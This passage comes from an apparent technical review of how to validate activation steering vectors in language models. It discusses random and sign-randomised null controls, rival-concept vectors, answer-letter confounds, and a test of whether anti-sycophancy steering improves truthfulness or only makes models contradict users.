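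These figures pool three null families that differ in other ways, and they cover only one behaviour at one layer. They are consistent with the earlier finding that nearly perpendicular vectors for the same behaviour steer about equally well, which suggests that a large steering effect only loosely constrains where a vector points.

### Directions that passed

Failing the audit is informative only if some directions can pass it. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a later version of the audit on two further behaviours, continuing English text in French and avoiding toxic language, in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They used 512 test items and 999 draws per null family. The French direction met both criteria in both models, while the detoxification direction met both only in DeepSeek.

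However, these controls were tested against a different sign-randomised null. In every block of 16 pairs, exactly eight kept their sign and eight had it flipped, so any shift common to all the pairs cancels. (Balanced shuffles do the same for unpaired groups.) With independent flips, the null for a direction as consistent as the French one would have included many near-copies of that direction. The controls therefore show only that a direction can pass the balanced test, which is probably easier than the test with independent flips that the sycophancy direction failed. Repeating the sycophancy audit with balanced signs would show whether the near-copies caused the failure.

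The three passes are also fragile. Sign-flipping assumes that, without the behaviour, the two orientations of a pair are equally likely. Luo and colleagues relaxed this assumption with a sensitivity bound of Γ = 1.10, which is usually read as allowing odds of up to 1.1 to 1. None of the three results still passed in the worst case under that bound. This check is conservative because a small bias can add up over many pairs, but systematic differences in wording between the two sides could easily produce a bias of that size.

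### Why the mean of the null says little

Raj compared his 109 frozen CAA settings with 20 null directions of each of three kinds: random directions of the same length, sign-randomised directions, and random directions that disturbed prompts about other behaviours as much as CAA did. CAA's average effect on the target answer's probability was 0.124, while the null directions' average effect was within 0.014 of zero for every kind and every model.

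Symmetry nearly guarantees this seemingly decisive difference between CAA and the null's mean. Any set of random signs is as likely as the opposite set, which gives −v instead of v. If a small push along v changes the score by αv·s, a push along −v changes it by −αv·s, and the two cancel. The average is therefore zero even if every null direction steers as strongly as CAA, half of them one way and half the other. The same holds for random directions. Subtracting the null's mean from 0.124 leaves the original effect unchanged, so this comparison is itself a mild form of circular validation.

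The symmetry is only approximate for stronger pushes. In the SteerCheck audit, random directions raised the anti-sycophancy score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of CAA's effect. This may be because the unsteered model favoured the sycophantic answers and general disruption weakened that preference.

The spread of the null is more informative. Raj also reports how often CAA beat the 97.5th percentile of each set of 20 draws.

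| Model | Random, equal length | Sign-randomised | Random, equal disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 53% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 79% | 83% |
| All settings | 96% | 72% | 84% |

In Llama 3.1, the sign-randomised directions had an average effect of 0.003, but this average does not show that CAA did not clearly beat them at nearly half of the settings.

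With only 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile lies just below the largest draw, and another null direction would exceed it 5–10% of the time. Every figure in the table is far above 5–10%, so the effects depend on the learned direction. The 53% is harder to interpret because Raj rescaled the sign-randomised directions to the length of the CAA vector, so they may well include near-copies of it. If their cosines were spread as widely as in Luo and colleagues' audit, the closest of 20 draws would typically have a cosine of about 0.9 with the CAA vector.

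Specificity can also differ between models given the same kind of vector. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered models towards simple tasks such as translating a word into Spanish. Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task, while Qwen responded to several structured directions of the same length. The effective vectors were 26 times as long as the natural change in activation in Llama and 77 times in Qwen, so both models were far from their usual state.

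### When random vectors do as well

Some steering directions work no better than random ones. Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, tried to improve pneumonia detection in three models that read chest X-rays. They built one vector from written statements about pneumonia and another from X-rays with and without pneumonia. As a control, they built a third from affirmative and negative phrasings, to push the model towards answering "Yes".

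In MedGemma, the vector from the pneumonia statements and the "Yes" vector both raised the F1 score (which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught) from 0.58 to 0.87 at an alarm threshold of 0.5. The unsteered model had been answering "No" too often for that threshold, so any push towards "Yes" would have helped.

For each vector, Farina and colleagues tested 20 random vectors at the same layer and strength. In the model CheXOne, all three chosen vectors scored within or near the range of the random ones. In MedGemma, two of the three chosen vectors overlapped with or came close to the random range. The comparison even favoured the chosen vectors, because Farina and colleagues had selected the layer and strength to suit them.

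Choosing the threshold on separate images removed most of the apparent gains. MedGemma's F1 was 0.89 without steering and between 0.885 and 0.899 with it. The vector from pneumonia statements had outperformed the random vectors in this model, so its effect on the scores was real, but it did not improve diagnosis.

Only NV-Reason still improved, from an F1 of 0.769 to 0.862 with the statements and 0.873 with the X-rays. Its starting score was no better than labelling every image as pneumonia, which also gives 0.769 because the test set has 390 X-rays with pneumonia and 234 without. The unsteered model also assigned very little probability to "Yes" or "No" as its next word, so steering may have helped mainly by making it answer in the required form.

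### Rival vectors as controls

The "Yes" vector exposed the problem in MedGemma more clearly than random vectors could, because it shared a specific suspected component with the disease vectors. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) turns this idea into a general test by comparing a vector with one built in the same way for a rival concept and scoring every response for both concepts.

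The rival frameworks are Kantian ethics, in which the rule behind an act matters, and act utilitarianism, in which only the resulting welfare matters. For each framework, the researchers subtracted activations under a neutral instruction from activations under an instruction to apply that framework. They then steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on new moral dilemmas. A language model scored how far each answer applied each framework, from 0 to 1.

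Xu and Sun measure specificity as each framework's score under its own vector minus its score under the rival framework's vector. They average the two differences and set 1/12 in advance as the smallest useful value. On 32 dilemmas, the averages were 0.021, 0.012 and 0.001 in the three models, with upper confidence bounds of at most 0.035. Written instructions to apply one framework or the other produced differences of 0.81 to 0.99. The two vectors gave word-for-word identical answers in 5% to 33% of cases, depending on the model.

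Most of this follows from how similar the two vectors are. They are a + b and a − b, where a is the part they share and b is the part that distinguishes them. If both have length 1 and their cosine is c, the squared length of b is (1 − c)/2. The measured cosines were 0.85 to 0.90, so b accounts for only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework, so adding the "Kantian" vector is mostly like asking the model to use ethical theory in general.

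Sign-randomised directions cannot separate the effect of requesting a framework from the effect of choosing Kant, because flipping a pair reverses both. Random directions lack the component for requesting a framework, so in a comparison with them, any effect of that component will look like an effect of Kantianism. The rival vector contains this component with the same sign, so subtracting one score from the other removes the component's contribution.

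Part of the similarity may come from weak steering, since two vectors that do very little will look alike. In the main experiment, the vectors had at most half their natural length, and none produced a useful gain in its own framework's score on new dilemmas. Xu and Sun also tried the natural length and twice that length, but the pairs still reached at most about a sixth of the separation that instructions achieved. Only OLMo reached the useful margin, and there both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, one more than the other.

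Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone passed the same test. The cosine similarity between them was only 0.2 to 0.5, and at twice their natural length their specificity was 0.22 to 0.28 in all three models. Steering can therefore separate rival concepts when their instructions have less in common.

### Meaning or answer letter

In multiple-choice data, the shared element can be the answer letters. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built CAA vectors from questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in some setting. Answer A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions.

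Suppose a vector pushes from "taboo" towards "expected", and in the test A means "expected", B means "taboo" and C means "normal". If the vector follows meaning, it should favour A over B, but if it follows the letters' old meanings, it should still favour C over A.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Effect along the old letters | Effect along the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
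| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The six assignments pair every meaning with every letter equally often. If the effect is the sum of a letter part and a meaning part, averaging the last column cancels the letter part and leaves 1.0, while averaging the middle column cancels the meaning part and leaves 3.6. These add up to 4.6, almost exactly the original effect, so about four fifths of it came from the letters. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length from all these numbers, but that control did not reveal the problem.

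They also traced the letter effect to a small subspace that especially affects the choice of letter. The part of the vector in this subspace made up 15% of its squared length and produced 96% of the letter effect. When they extracted the vector at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, the letter effect fell by 98%. The effect on meaning was also close to zero, so extracting the vector earlier did not produce a better one.

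A fixed link between letters and meanings is an extreme case. Panickssery and colleagues vary which letter shows the behaviour across their pairs, which should cancel much of the letter's contribution to the vector. Gao and colleagues tested a similar approach. Averaging vectors built under all six assignments of letters to meanings reduced the advantage of letters over meaning in all four models, though Mistral still followed letters slightly more. The balance also depends on the model and the data. In a fuller test that varied the symbols and their order, Qwen followed meaning more than letters even with the original vector, and on a dataset of everyday social judgements, the average effect across the four models followed meaning under every reassignment.

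### Correcting the user or contradicting the user

The direction in the SteerCheck audit has a similar confound. In its contrast pairs, the non-sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". A vector that only favours contradiction could have produced the whole effect of 4.23, and comparison with the three null families would not have revealed this.

Luo and colleagues used 64 science facts to test whether steering made models more truthful or just more likely to contradict the user. Each fact had two versions, one in which the user states a wrong answer and one in which the user states the right one. A vector that makes the model truthful should raise the correct answer's score in the first version without lowering it in the second. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the correct answer's score in all four cases when the user was wrong.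 In three of them it also lowered that score when the user was right, as a tendency to contradict the user would. In the fourth case, where Qwen chose between complete responses, the score rose when the user was wrong, but accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.1%.

Three people then rated short free-text answers to the same questions. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share of answers that stated the correct fact to a mistaken user by 17 percentage points, with no loss when the user was right. In Qwen, the gain was under two points and could easily be chance. These ratings reversed the earlier ranking of the two models. Qwen had shown the large effect on logits and the only acceptable result on the paired scores, while DeepSeek's scores had suggested that steering just made it contradict users, whether or not they were right.
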